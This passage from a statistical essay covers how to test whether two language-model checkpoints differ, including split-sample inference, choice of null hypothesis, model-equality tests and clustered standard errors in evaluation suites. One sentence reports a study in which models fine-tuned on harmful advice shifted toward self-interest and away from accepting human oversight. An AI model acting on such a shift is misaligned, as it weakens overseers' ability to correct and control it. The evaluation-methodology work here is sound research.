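Suppose the share of answers with disclaimers is six percentage points higher for checkpoint 2 than for checkpoint 1, and the two use lists equally often. The developer splits the 600 items 50 times, and a language model writes one hypothesis per split. In 35 splits the hypothesis is, in varying words, that checkpoint 2 adds disclaimers, and in the other 15 it is that checkpoint 2 uses more lists. The variance of the paired differences is 1/9, as before.

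If the developer fixes the dictionary beforehand as a list of 1,000 features that includes "contains a disclaimer", each feature has a p-value in every split, and its combined p-value supports a claim about that feature. But with a fixed list, the developer does not need to split the data. Testing all 1,000 features on all 600 items with Bonferroni's rule detects the six-point rise in disclaimers about 64% of the time. Splitting repeatedly and doubling the median p-value detects it about 44% of the time, even if every split selects disclaimers along with 19 other features.

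A much larger dictionary does not change this. With 65,000 SAE features, the whole-sample test detects the rise about 30% of the time. Doubling the median p-value would rarely detect it, because a selection step strict enough to keep only 20 features would miss disclaimers in more than two thirds of splits.

A claim about an SAE feature also depends on its label. Barez and colleagues describe how a specific feature can take over part of a general one, so that a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short". A general disclaimer feature might similarly miss medical disclaimers.

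The developer could also combine the 50 p-values by doubling their median, even though they test different sentences. If the median is 0.003, the combined p-value is 0.006. This p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that none of the sentences the language model might have written describes a real difference. Rejecting that hypothesis means only that the checkpoints differ somehow. The calculation doesn't use the sentences, so it cannot show, for example, that disclaimers changed and lists did not.

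The developer can collect the hypotheses from all 50 splits and test them on 600 new items. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (Stensrud, 2026) compares this separation of exploration and testing to medical research, where pilot studies shape the protocol and a phase 3 trial tests it on new data. With a Bonferroni correction for all 50 hypotheses, the test detects the rise in disclaimers about 87% of the time. Merging duplicates to leave 12 hypotheses raises this to 94%.

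The original test halves cannot replace the new items. Each of the 600 items was in the selection half in about 25 of the splits, so the combined list of hypotheses reflects all of them. A developer can often get new items easily, because this takes only more prompts and responses. Kempf and colleagues' judge evaluates up to ten hypotheses at once, so testing 50 hypotheses on 600 items would take 3,000 calls. This option gives the clearest claim, because each hypothesis has its own p-value from data that was not used to write it.

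Economists have a similar problem when they ask who benefits most from a policy. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues analysed an experiment on access to microcredit that covered 5,551 households in 162 Moroccan villages. They split the households in half 100 times. Each time, they trained a model on one half to predict which households would benefit most, and used the other half to test the predictions. Each split identifies a different group, so it estimates a different quantity. *Data-adaptive statistics for multiple hypothesis testing in high-dimensional settings* (2017) calls such a quantity a data-adaptive target parameter.

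Chernozhukov and colleagues report twice the median p-value. For a confidence interval, they use the median of the splits' lower limits and the median of their upper limits.

In the developer's example, each split's target is the true difference for the hypothesis written in that split. The average target is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 points, and the median target is 6. The average is useful for judging the search procedure because it measures how well the language model's hypotheses predict differences on new items, but neither disclaimers nor lists changed by 4.2 points.

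Inference on either target also requires conditions that may not hold here. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* explains that the interval for the median target requires the splits' targets to be close together, but here they are 0 and 6 points, about three standard errors apart. Fava's theorem for the average requires a fixed limit, which may not exist because a language model may keep alternating between disclaimers and lists.

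The median approach can also be slow and conservative. Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, tested it with 250 splits on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. Its 95% intervals contained the true value nearly 100% of the time, with either medians or means. Their alternative, which divides the data once into three or five parts and tests on each part in turn, was less conservative and needed about a fortieth of the computation. With five parts, a developer who pays a language model to write each hypothesis would pay for five calls instead of 250, although the estimate would still depend on how the data happened to be divided.

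### Matching hypotheses by meaning

Pope and colleagues group hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together over a shared set of responses, which matches them by what they measure rather than by their wording. A language model can judge whether two hypotheses mean the same thing, but similar sentences can describe different behaviour. For example, "more cautious" and "adds disclaimers" may seem equivalent, but a checkpoint that adds more disclaimers may also refuse less often, so whether it is "more cautious" depends on the judge's criteria.

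Matching can be valid if the developer fixes in advance a list of themes and a rule that assigns any sentence to a theme. In each split, a theme's p-value is the smallest adjusted p-value among its hypotheses, or 1 if it has none. The themes then act as features, so the earlier proof of FWER control applies. A significant result for a theme means that at least one sentence assigned to it describes a real difference.

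Choosing the matching rule after seeing the test results reintroduces selection bias. Suppose the developer groups only hypotheses with p-values of 0.025 or less and leaves out the splits that have none. Twice the median of that group is then always at most 0.05. Assigning a p-value of 1 to the omitted splits prevents this error when the two versions behave the same, but it does not help when they differ in some way other than the one being claimed. If checkpoint 2 differs only in writing shorter answers, a hypothesis such as "gives shorter, more guarded answers" may have a small p-value because of the length. A developer who then groups it under "caution" will report a rise in caution that did not happen.

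If the developer creates themes by clustering the hypotheses from all 50 splits, those themes depend on every item, including each split's test half, so hiding the p-values does not completely solve the problem. The developer could instead develop the themes on an earlier pair of checkpoints. They can also merge hypotheses however they like if they test them on fresh items and finish merging before looking at the new results.

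## Identical models or no average difference: which null hypothesis is tested

"The two checkpoints behave the same" can mean at least three null hypotheses, and a procedure can control false positives for one but not for another. The earlier calculations mostly tested whether a feature's mean paired difference is zero over a population of items. A developer could instead test whether the checkpoints' responses have the same distribution on every item, or whether a feature has the same average for both checkpoints on the 600 prompts in this suite.

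### Three null hypotheses

Language models usually sample their responses at random, so each checkpoint has a probability distribution over possible responses to item i. Write Pᵢ for checkpoint 1's distribution and Qᵢ for checkpoint 2's. For a given feature, let δᵢ be the expected paired difference on item i, which is what the developer would find by averaging over an unlimited number of responses from each checkpoint. The three hypotheses are then:

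- Identical-output null: Pᵢ = Qᵢ for every item i.
- Zero-average null: the mean of δᵢ over the population from which the items come is zero.
- Fixed-benchmark null: (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n = 0 for the n items in the suite.

If the identical-output null is true, every δᵢ is zero for every feature, so the other two nulls are true as well. The reverse does not hold. Suppose half of the source passages are medical and half are legal. Checkpoint 1 refuses each prompt with probability 10%, while checkpoint 2 refuses medical prompts with probability 20% and never refuses legal ones. Both refuse 10% of prompts on average, so the zero-average null is true for refusals even though the checkpoints' refusal probabilities differ on every prompt.

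The fixed-benchmark null is true for this pair if the suite of 60 has 30 medical and 30 legal passages. If the draw produces 33 medical passages and 27 legal ones, checkpoint 2's expected refusal rate on the suite is 11%, and the fixed-benchmark null is false.

In practice, too, a model can change while its average score stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, the clearest shifts were in self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, but the overall score across all seven did not change.

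*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over a broader population of similar questions. The two need different calculations of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. One model answers 50 correctly and another answers 52 correctly, and neither ever changes its answers. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the gap of two is weak evidence that it is better across the population, because each model's count would vary with a standard deviation of about five from one random set of 100 questions to another. Running the same questions again would not reveal this variation.

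### An exact test of the identical-output null

Suppose the developer samples one response from each checkpoint on every prompt, independently of all the others. Under the identical-output null, the two responses to a prompt come from the same distribution, so it makes no difference which of them has the label "checkpoint 2". This gives a simple test:

1. Compute a statistic from the real data, such as the largest absolute z-score among the 1,000 features.
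2. For each item, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two checkpoints' responses, along with all their feature scores.
3. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. If C of the recomputed values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + C)/(1 + B).

Under the null hypothesis, the real statistic and the B recomputed ones are exchangeable, so the chance that the real one is among the k largest is at most k/(B + 1), ignoring ties. Ties can only make the test more conservative. The p-value is therefore valid at any sample size, without a normal approximation. The statistic can even be the smallest combined p-value from the whole multi-split procedure, as long as the developer reruns every step, including selection, after each round of swaps.

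For refusals alone, swapping matters only on the 48 prompts where one checkpoint refused and the other answered. Checkpoint 2 refused on 36 of them. The exact p-value, 0.0007, is the probability that 48 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 36 to 12. The z-test gave 0.0005.

The swap test remains exact when ten prompts share a passage. Some passages may well provoke more refusals than others, so each checkpoint's scores can be strongly correlated within a passage. But if both checkpoints have the same distribution on each prompt, any difference between their scores comes from random sampling, which is independent from prompt to prompt. The paired differences within a passage are then uncorrelated.

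The responses have to be independent. If a checkpoint answers all ten prompts on a passage in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence its later ones, so the developer must swap the whole conversation as a unit.

Both checkpoints should also run on the same inference software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that outputs from two deployments of one model can differ substantially, even when a reputable provider runs one of them, and attributed this to different inference software. A test that rejects the identical-output null in this case correctly detects a difference in outputs, but it doesn't show that someone changed the model.

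### Tests that compare whole responses

The swap test can detect only differences that affect the chosen statistic. Other researchers have designed tests of the identical-output null that do not require a list of features.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted users to be able to check whether a company that serves a model over the internet has altered it. Their test collects completions of the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the company. It measures the similarity of two completions by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is

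average similarity within the trusted copy's completions + average similarity within the company's − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the distributions are identical, this is zero apart from chance. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at reduced numerical precision or carried a watermark. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

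The longer 2024 version of *Model Equality Testing* explains that the similarity measure misses some differences between models because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, if one model says "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another says "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, each word appears half the time in each position for both models. The test could not tell them apart with any number of samples.

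Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meanings of responses instead of their tokens. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, tests one prompt at a time. It samples several responses before and after a change and converts each into a vector representing its meaning. It then compares the similarity scores between pairs of original responses with the scores between original and new responses. To get a p-value, the method randomly reassigns the responses to the two groups and redoes the comparison. Shuffling the similarity scores directly would be invalid, because scores that involve the same response are correlated.

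In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues told models to play a role before answering a medical question. None of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, significantly changed GPT-4's answers, and neither did playing a child or a robot from the future. Playing a comedian or a reviewer for a machine-learning conference did change them significantly.

Rauba and colleagues also compared several other models with GPT-4, and only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The others are unlikely to have exactly the same output distribution as GPT-4, so their non-significant results probably reflect the small number of samples and a measure that discards most of the text. They also say that a non-significant result does not imply identical distributions.

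In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which even a tiny change to a model would show in its answers. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model normally begins its answer with the most probable token. On some prompts two tokens are tied for most probable, and either can appear. A slight change to the model's parameters breaks the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send many short random inputs three times each and keep those that give more than one first token. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later compare three new answers per prompt with them.

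The simplest version reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. With two equally likely tokens and three new answers, all three would be the same 25% of the time, so testing a single prompt would cause many false alarms. For monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues averaged the size of the difference across prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They followed 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight such changes. One matched a provider's announcement that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

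### Why a rejection often says little

These tests also show that very little training can make the identical-output null false. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate. Their test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data (42 training steps), even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on prompts from Wikipedia. Chauvin and colleagues' method could often detect a single training step, with an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance).

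A developer who has retrained a model therefore already knows that the identical-output null is false. If a test is sensitive to the kind of difference that exists, its power approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. A rejection then mainly shows that the developer collected enough data, not whether the model refuses more often or whether anyone would notice the change. The identical-output null is more useful when the models are supposed to be the same, for example when a company claims to serve an unmodified model.

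The zero-average null is also unlikely to be exactly true, because retraining will rarely leave the average refusal rate exactly unchanged. But a test of this null concerns a named behaviour, and the developer can report the estimated change with a confidence interval. A change too small to matter will also usually go undetected. With the variance of 1/9 used earlier, reliably detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points would take about 870,000 items. When Kaplan's method finds no change, its output also includes how large a change could have gone undetected, which is more informative than only a failure to reject the null.

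### What comparing a checkpoint with itself can check

Evaluators often test their procedure by running it on two sets of responses from the same model. Kaplan calls this a null test and compares it to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice. The comparison should show no difference apart from noise in the model's sampling and the judge's ratings. This noise is worth measuring, since Kaplan cites earlier work in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers that differed from their earlier ones in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

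Comparing a checkpoint with itself can also reveal serious mistakes in the analysis. For example, if the developer accidentally tests hypotheses on the same responses that suggested them, the procedure will report differences far too often. But both sets of responses come from the same distribution on every item, so the comparison checks the procedure only under the identical-output null.

In the medical and legal example, suppose the developer uses the ordinary z-test and ignores the fact that ten prompts share each passage. When they compare checkpoint 1 with itself, the paired differences are uncorrelated and the false positive rate is the intended 5%, so even thousands of repetitions would not reveal a problem. When they compare checkpoint 1 with checkpoint 2, the zero-average null is still true for refusals, but the test rejects it about 11% of the time over random draws of 60 passages.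 This happens because all ten prompts on a medical passage have an expected difference of +10 points and all ten on a legal passage have one of −10, so the suite contains less independent evidence than the z-test assumes.

The swap test has nearly the same error rate here, because swapping each prompt separately breaks up the groups of ten. Its p-value is exact for the identical-output null and too small for the zero-average null. A check of the zero-average null would need to keep these shared differences but make their average zero, for example by swapping the labels of whole passages.

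Kaplan's own analysis accounts for such groups. Two of his three question sets contain 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and he resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. His null test could not have shown that this was necessary, because one would expect a model compared with itself to pass even if he had treated all 180 paraphrases as independent.

In the unlearning experiment of Pope and colleagues, no hypothesis passed on the Persona prompts. They conclude that their pipeline "does not hallucinate differences" when effects are absent. The experiment supports this for two models that behave almost identically on a set of prompts, but it provides little evidence about models whose differences on many individual prompts cancel out on average.

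### When the benchmark is the whole target

Sometimes the developer does care about particular items. Wang mentions a driving theory test with published questions and a list of specific unsolved research problems. For a fixed benchmark, the only relevant randomness is in the responses. If each checkpoint answers every item K times, the standard error of the mean difference is

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ (v₁ᵢ + v₂ᵢ)/K ]

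where v₁ᵢ and v₂ᵢ are the variances of the two checkpoints' scores on item i. Correlated items do not affect this formula, because the items are fixed and the responses are independent.

With one response per item, a fixed-benchmark test and a zero-average test may give similar answers if the items are independent. Wang found that in paired comparisons, sampling responses usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from sampling. Once the developer averages many responses per item, the two tests diverge. In the suite with 33 medical passages and 20 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, a fixed-benchmark test detects the one-point rise in refusals about three quarters of the time, even though the rise is real only on these 600 prompts and does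 not exist in the population.

When the items are split into a selection half and a test half, the fixed-benchmark null can be true for the whole benchmark but false in each half. Suppose the suite has 30 passages of each kind, so that the null is true for refusals. A random half of the prompts might contain 156 medical and 144 legal ones. The true mean difference is then +0.4 points in that half and −0.4 in the other. The single-split p-value therefore tests a hypothesis about the test half instead of the benchmark, and that hypothesis changes with every split.

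Collecting more responses makes this worse. If the standard error accounts only for the randomness in responses, a 5% test on a random half of the prompts rejects about 12% of the time with 20 responses per prompt and about 46% of the time with 200. Including the variation between prompts in the standard error would remove the excess rejections for a feature chosen in advance, but would lose much of the precision gained from the extra responses.

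The developer can avoid the problem by splitting the responses instead of the prompts. With 20 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, they randomly assign ten to the selection half and ten to the test half. Both halves contain all 600 prompts, so they have the same true mean as the benchmark. The responses to each prompt are independent draws, so the sampling errors in the two halves are independent. A test based on the formula above, with K = 10, then gives a valid single-split p-value for the fixed-benchmark null, up to the normal approximation. The developer can repeat the split and combine the p-values as before.

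Pope and colleagues instead keep all responses to a prompt in the same set, which is right for a claim about new prompts. If the suite happens to contain 33 medical passages, splitting each prompt's responses between the halves puts the same surplus in both. A rise in refusals will then tend to appear in the selection half and again in the test half, although refusals have not risen in the population. Putting responses to the same prompt in both halves therefore causes leakage under the zero-average null but not under the fixed-benchmark null, so the developer has to choose the null hypothesis before deciding how to split the data.

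## How dependence between evaluation items breaks the method

The multi-split method allows for dependence between p-values and between features, but not between evaluation items. The p-values from different splits are dependent because every split reuses the same items, and the proof of the multi-split rule accounts for this. Bonferroni's correction within each split holds however the features depend on each other.

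The proof and the correction both assume that each single-split p-value is valid, so neither covers dependence between items. Each p-value comes from a test that treats the 300 items in the test half as independent of one another and of the items in the selection half.

In the running example, each of the 60 passages appears in ten prompts. If checkpoint 2 has become more cautious about one passage's subject, it will probably refuse several of those ten prompts. This correlation makes the ordinary standard error too small. It also makes the two halves of a random split dependent, because most passages have prompts in both. Both problems arise under the zero-average null, which is the null used in this section unless otherwise stated.

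### The design effect

A cluster is a group of related items, such as ten prompts on one passage. The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the paired differences of two items in the same cluster. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives an equivalent definition for repeated runs of a task: ρ is the between-task variance of the paired differences divided by their total variance, which also includes the variation from one run of a task to the next.

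To see what ρ does to the standard error, let each paired difference have variance σ² and add up the m differences in one cluster. The items themselves contribute mσ² to the variance of the sum. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different items contributes another ρσ². The total is

mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the items were independent, the variance would be mσ², so clustering multiplies the variance by D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The standard error grows by a factor of √D.

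Suppose ρ is 0.2 in the running example. With ten prompts per passage, D is 2.8, so the 600 prompts carry as much information as 214 independent ones. The correct standard error is 1.67 times the ordinary one. The z-score for the rise in refusals falls from 3.5 to 2.1, and its p-value rises from 0.0005 to about 0.04. The smallest change the developer can reliably detect grows from 3.8 points to 6.4.

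A small correlation can matter if the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 paraphrases per family with a correlation of 0.1, which makes D 3.4 and the effective sample size 29% of the nominal one. In the earlier medical and legal example, ρ was about 0.06 and D was 1.5, which was enough to raise the false positive rate from 5% to 11%.

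Variation that both checkpoints share cancels in the paired differences, so only passages that affect the two checkpoints differently contribute to ρ. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, D was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. That correction suits comparisons between groups of prompts. Applied to comparisons between the models, it would reduce the effective sample size, even though using the same prompts for all four models makes those comparisons more precise.

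### Leakage between the halves

For some of the 1,000 features, the suite will by chance contain a surplus of passages on which checkpoint 2 scores higher. Randomly dividing the prompts puts much of that surplus in both halves, and so does splitting the responses to each prompt. Searching the selection half then finds a feature with an especially large surplus, and the test half appears to confirm a difference on that feature.

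Correcting the standard error does not solve this problem. A larger standard error accounts for a wider spread around zero, but leakage moves the centre of the distribution away from zero for the feature the developer chose.

To measure the two problems separately, suppose that none of the 1,000 features has changed on average, that the features are independent of each other, and that each has ρ = 0.2. The developer picks the feature with the largest rise in the selection half and tests for a rise in the test half, one-sided at 5%. The test uses either the naive standard error, which treats prompts as independent, or a clustered one. Miller gives a clustered formula for paired differences, which can be written as

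SE = (1/n) √[ Σ (sum of dᵢ − d̄ over the items in a cluster)² ]

where the outer sum runs over the clusters. Deviations in the same direction within a cluster reinforce each other before the formula squares them, so the result grows when related items move together.

For a random division of the prompts, the calculation has five steps:

1. A prompt in the test half has nine others from its passage. On average, 9 × 299/599 = 4.49 of them are also in the test half and 9 × 300/599 = 4.51 are in the selection half.
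2. The design effect within the test half is therefore 1 + 4.49 × 0.2 = 1.90.
3. The correlation between a feature's mean in one half and its mean in the other is 4.51 × 0.2 / 1.90 = 0.475.
4. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal values is 3.24 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With the correct standard error, the chosen feature's z-score in the test half therefore has a mean of 0.475 × 3.24 = 1.54, instead of zero. Its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.475² + 0.475² × 0.35²) = 0.90.
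5. This z-score exceeds 1.645 with probability 1 − Φ((1.645 − 1.54)/0.90), or 45%. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of √1.90 = 1.38, so the correct z-score only has to exceed 1.645/1.38 = 1.19. The probability of that is 65%.

The table compares this with two other ways of dividing the prompts. Every rate should be 5%.

| Division of the prompts | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error |
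|---|---|---|
| At random | 65% | 45% |
| At random, but five from each passage in each half | 75% | 57% |
| By whole passages | 16% | 5% |

Splitting each passage's prompts evenly between the halves makes the problem worse. Each prompt then has exactly four companions in its own half and five in the other, so D is 1.8 and the correlation between the halves rises to 1.0/1.8 = 0.56. If the developer instead keeps passages whole, the correlation is zero because the halves have no passage in common. The design effect within the test half is then the full 2.8, and a naive test rejects with probability 1 − Φ(1.645/1.67), or 16%. The clustered test's 5% rejection rate assumes that the standard error is known. Estimating it from 30 passages with the formula above raises the rate to nearly 6%.

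Leakage causes most of the false positives in the first row. If the developer had chosen the feature before seeing any data, the naive test on a random half would have a false positive rate of 12%. Choosing the best of 1,000 features raises that to 65%. Using clustered standard errors but still dividing the prompts at random would lower the rate only to 45%.

These figures depend on the assumed correlation. With ρ = 0.05, the naive and clustered rates are 18% and 14% for a random division, and 9% and 5% for whole passages. With ρ = 0.01, both rates are about 7% for a random division, which few developers would worry about. Overlap between features also lowers the rates, because it leaves fewer distinct chances to find a large surplus. If the 1,000 features behaved like 100 independent ones, the rates in the first row would be 50% and 31%.

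### Why strict thresholds suffer most

A developer might hope that a strict significance level would leave some room for error. In fact, the relative error is larger at strict levels. If the standard error is too small by a factor of √D, a two-sided test with critical value z has a true level of

2 × [1 − Φ(z/√D)]

The next table applies this to a design effect of 2.8, without any leakage.

| Nominal level | Critical value z | z/√2.8 | True level | True level divided by nominal |
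|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.17 | 0.24 | 5 |
| 0.00125 | 3.23 | 1.93 | 0.054 | 43 |
| 0.00005 | 4.06 | 2.42 | 0.015 | About 300 |

The tail probability of the normal distribution shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2), so dividing z by a constant changes it by a much larger factor when z is far from zero. For large z, the ratio in the last column is approximately √D × exp[(z²/2)(1 − 1/D)], which grows without limit as z increases.

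Each of these levels occurs in the running example. A single test uses 0.05. With 20 selected features, a rejection based on twice the median p-value requires unadjusted p-values of 0.00125 or less in at least half of the splits. Bonferroni's cut-off for 1,000 features is 0.00005. If none of the 1,000 features had changed on average, a developer who tested them all at that cut-off with naive standard errors would expect about 15 false positives, instead of the intended maximum of 0.05.

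The adaptive rule is even more vulnerable to dependence. It can reject based on slightly more than 5% of the splits, but with 20 selected features, the unadjusted p-value in those splits must be about 0.00003 or less. The true probability of a p-value that small is about 0.013, roughly 400 times the nominal 0.00003.

### Why more splits do not remove the error

Combining many splits removes the randomness from dividing the suite into halves, but not the error, which comes from the chance selection of passages in the suite.

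As before, suppose there are 1,000 independent features with ρ = 0.2, and none has changed on average. In each split, the developer selects the 20 features with the largest rises on one half, runs a one-sided test of each on the other half, and corrects for 20 tests. The table shows the approximate probability of reporting at least one false rise at a nominal FWER of 5%, either from one split or from doubling the median p-value over a very large number of splits.

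| Division and standard error | One split | Twice the median of many splits |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, naive | 97% | 86% |
| Random prompts, clustered | 48% | 17% |
| Whole passages, naive | 62% | 27% |
| Whole passages, clustered | 5% | Under 1% |

Using many splits lowers the rates because doubling the median p-value is conservative when the p-values are valid, as in the last row. In the other three rows, this offsets some of the error, but far too little.

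The errors that remain are also harder to spot. In a typical suite of 60 passages, the strongest of the 1,000 unchanged features has a naive z-score of 1.67 × 3.24 = 5.4 on the whole sample. Over random divisions of the prompts, its z-score in the test half averages 5.4/√2 = 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In about 80% of splits, the developer selects this feature and gets an adjusted p-value of 0.025 or less. Twice the median p-value is therefore at most 0.05, and a colleague who repeats the analysis with another random seed will report the same false rise. If each had used a single split, their results might have differed and alerted them to the problem. A new set of passages would usually expose the error, because the surplus would favour a different feature.

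### Correlation within passages and subjects

The assumed intraclass correlation of 0.2 can be checked against early measurements that Miller published in 2024, using Anthropic's models of the time. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading benchmark with 3,498 questions in 1,045 clusters. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. Given the average cluster sizes, these imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

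Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are out of date and the standard errors are for single models' scores. Pairing would remove whatever part of the correlation came from passages that are hard for every model.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) directly measured the correlation of paired differences within clusters. Kotawala used the answers of ten leading open models to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and treated its 14 subjects as clusters, with about 859 questions each. For the nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, the median correlation was only 0.001. Because the clusters are so large, even this correlation gives a design effect of 1.88.

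Some pairs had much larger correlations. The models in fourth and fifth place, for example, differed by 6.6 percentage points and had a correlation of 0.036, which gives a design effect of 31.5. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take 432 questions if they were independent, but with clustering it would take 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Kotawala attributes most of this gap to differences in specific subjects. The benchmark could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs even if its questions were treated as independent, and clustering raised that number to six.

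As a check, Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random. The correlation fell to about zero, and the number of unresolved pairs returned to four. The result also depends on how the analyst defines clusters. Splitting each subject in two gave five unresolved pairs, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine. The difficulty groups are less convincing as clusters because they are based on the scores of the same ten models.

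Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on the claim. If the developer wants to know only about these 14 subjects, they are not a random sample, and a model's being better at law and worse at physics does not add sampling error. The large design effects apply to claims about subjects outside the benchmark. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites the econometric principle that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled and how treatments were assigned, not on correlation alone. The case for clustering is clearer in the running example, because its source passages stand for a larger population of passages.

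Kotawala's clusters are about 86 times as large as those in the running example, so we can't use them to infer ρ for ten prompts on one passage. We would expect a higher correlation there, because two prompts on one passage have much more in common than two questions on law. But 0.2 is still an assumption, and the developer should estimate ρ separately for each feature.

### Templates, translations and users

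Many evaluation suites contain clusters that are less obvious than shared passages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that developers generate many safety prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. If a checkpoint learns to recognise one template, its behaviour changes on every prompt made from that template, and a random split puts some of those prompts in each half.

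The items in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) are clearly dependent because an algorithm generated its 6,690 multiple-choice questions on industrial maintenance from only 120 expert-written rules. In one of the paper's analyses, all 29 models answered the same 144 questions wrongly, and most of those questions came from a small set of rules. With about 56 questions per rule, even a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same rule would give a design effect of 12, leaving the equivalent of about 560 independent questions.

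The paper nevertheless calculates its leaderboard intervals as if the questions were independent. The top model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9%, each with a margin of about one point, so the two intervals barely overlap. A design effect of 12 would widen each margin to about 3.5 points. A paired comparison might still show a difference between the two models, since both presumably do badly on some of the same rules, but the published intervals aren't enough to tell.

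Translations create clusters too. MGSM contains each mathematics question in ten languages, and Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models scenarios about cultural values in both English and Russian. If the English version of a scenario is in the selection half and the Russian version is in the test half, the developer is testing a hypothesis on a translation of the data that suggested it. A change in how a checkpoint handles the scenario itself, rather than its wording, will show up in both halves.

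When prompts come from real conversations, each user's prompts may form a cluster. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* that one person typically asks several related questions and rates the answers. Their simulations show that valid inference about average ratings needs a variance estimate that accounts for this dependence. The paper also covers cases between two extremes. Each question counts as nearly one independent item if a user's questions are almost unrelated, while the effective sample size is the number of users if each user's questions are practically identical.

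### Repeated runs and repeated ratings

Developers often collect several responses per prompt, or several ratings per response, to reduce noise. The repeats form a cluster, and three recent studies found strong correlations within such clusters.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question from GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. Didenko and colleagues sampled each of 20 models 30 or 50 times per scenario at temperature zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The table gives the correlation between repeats on the same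 item and the number of independent observations those repeats are equivalent to under the design-effect formula.

| Study | Repeats per item | Intraclass correlation | Equivalent number of independent repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | 64 runs | 0.30 to 0.77 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | 64 runs | 0.50 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Didenko and colleagues | 30 or 50 responses | 0.75 to 1.00, median 0.985 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
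| Zhang and Martinez, main benchmark | 10 ratings | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |

Extra repeats soon add little, because the equivalent number of independent repeats approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. For the most consistent judge under the standard prompt, Zhang and Martinez calculate that going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number from 1.116 to 1.123.

A developer who pools repeats as if they were separate items can therefore get a standard error that is far too small. GPT-5 answered the 53 easiest GAIA questions 64 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same question was 0.774. Those 3,392 runs provide about as much information as 68 independent runs, so a standard error that treats every run as independent would be seven times too small. One formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* treats runs this way, although another in the same paper correctly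 separates the variation between questions from the variation between runs. Didenko and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the responses to each scenario first. They say that counting the 6,750 responses to their 225 scenarios as separate observations would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

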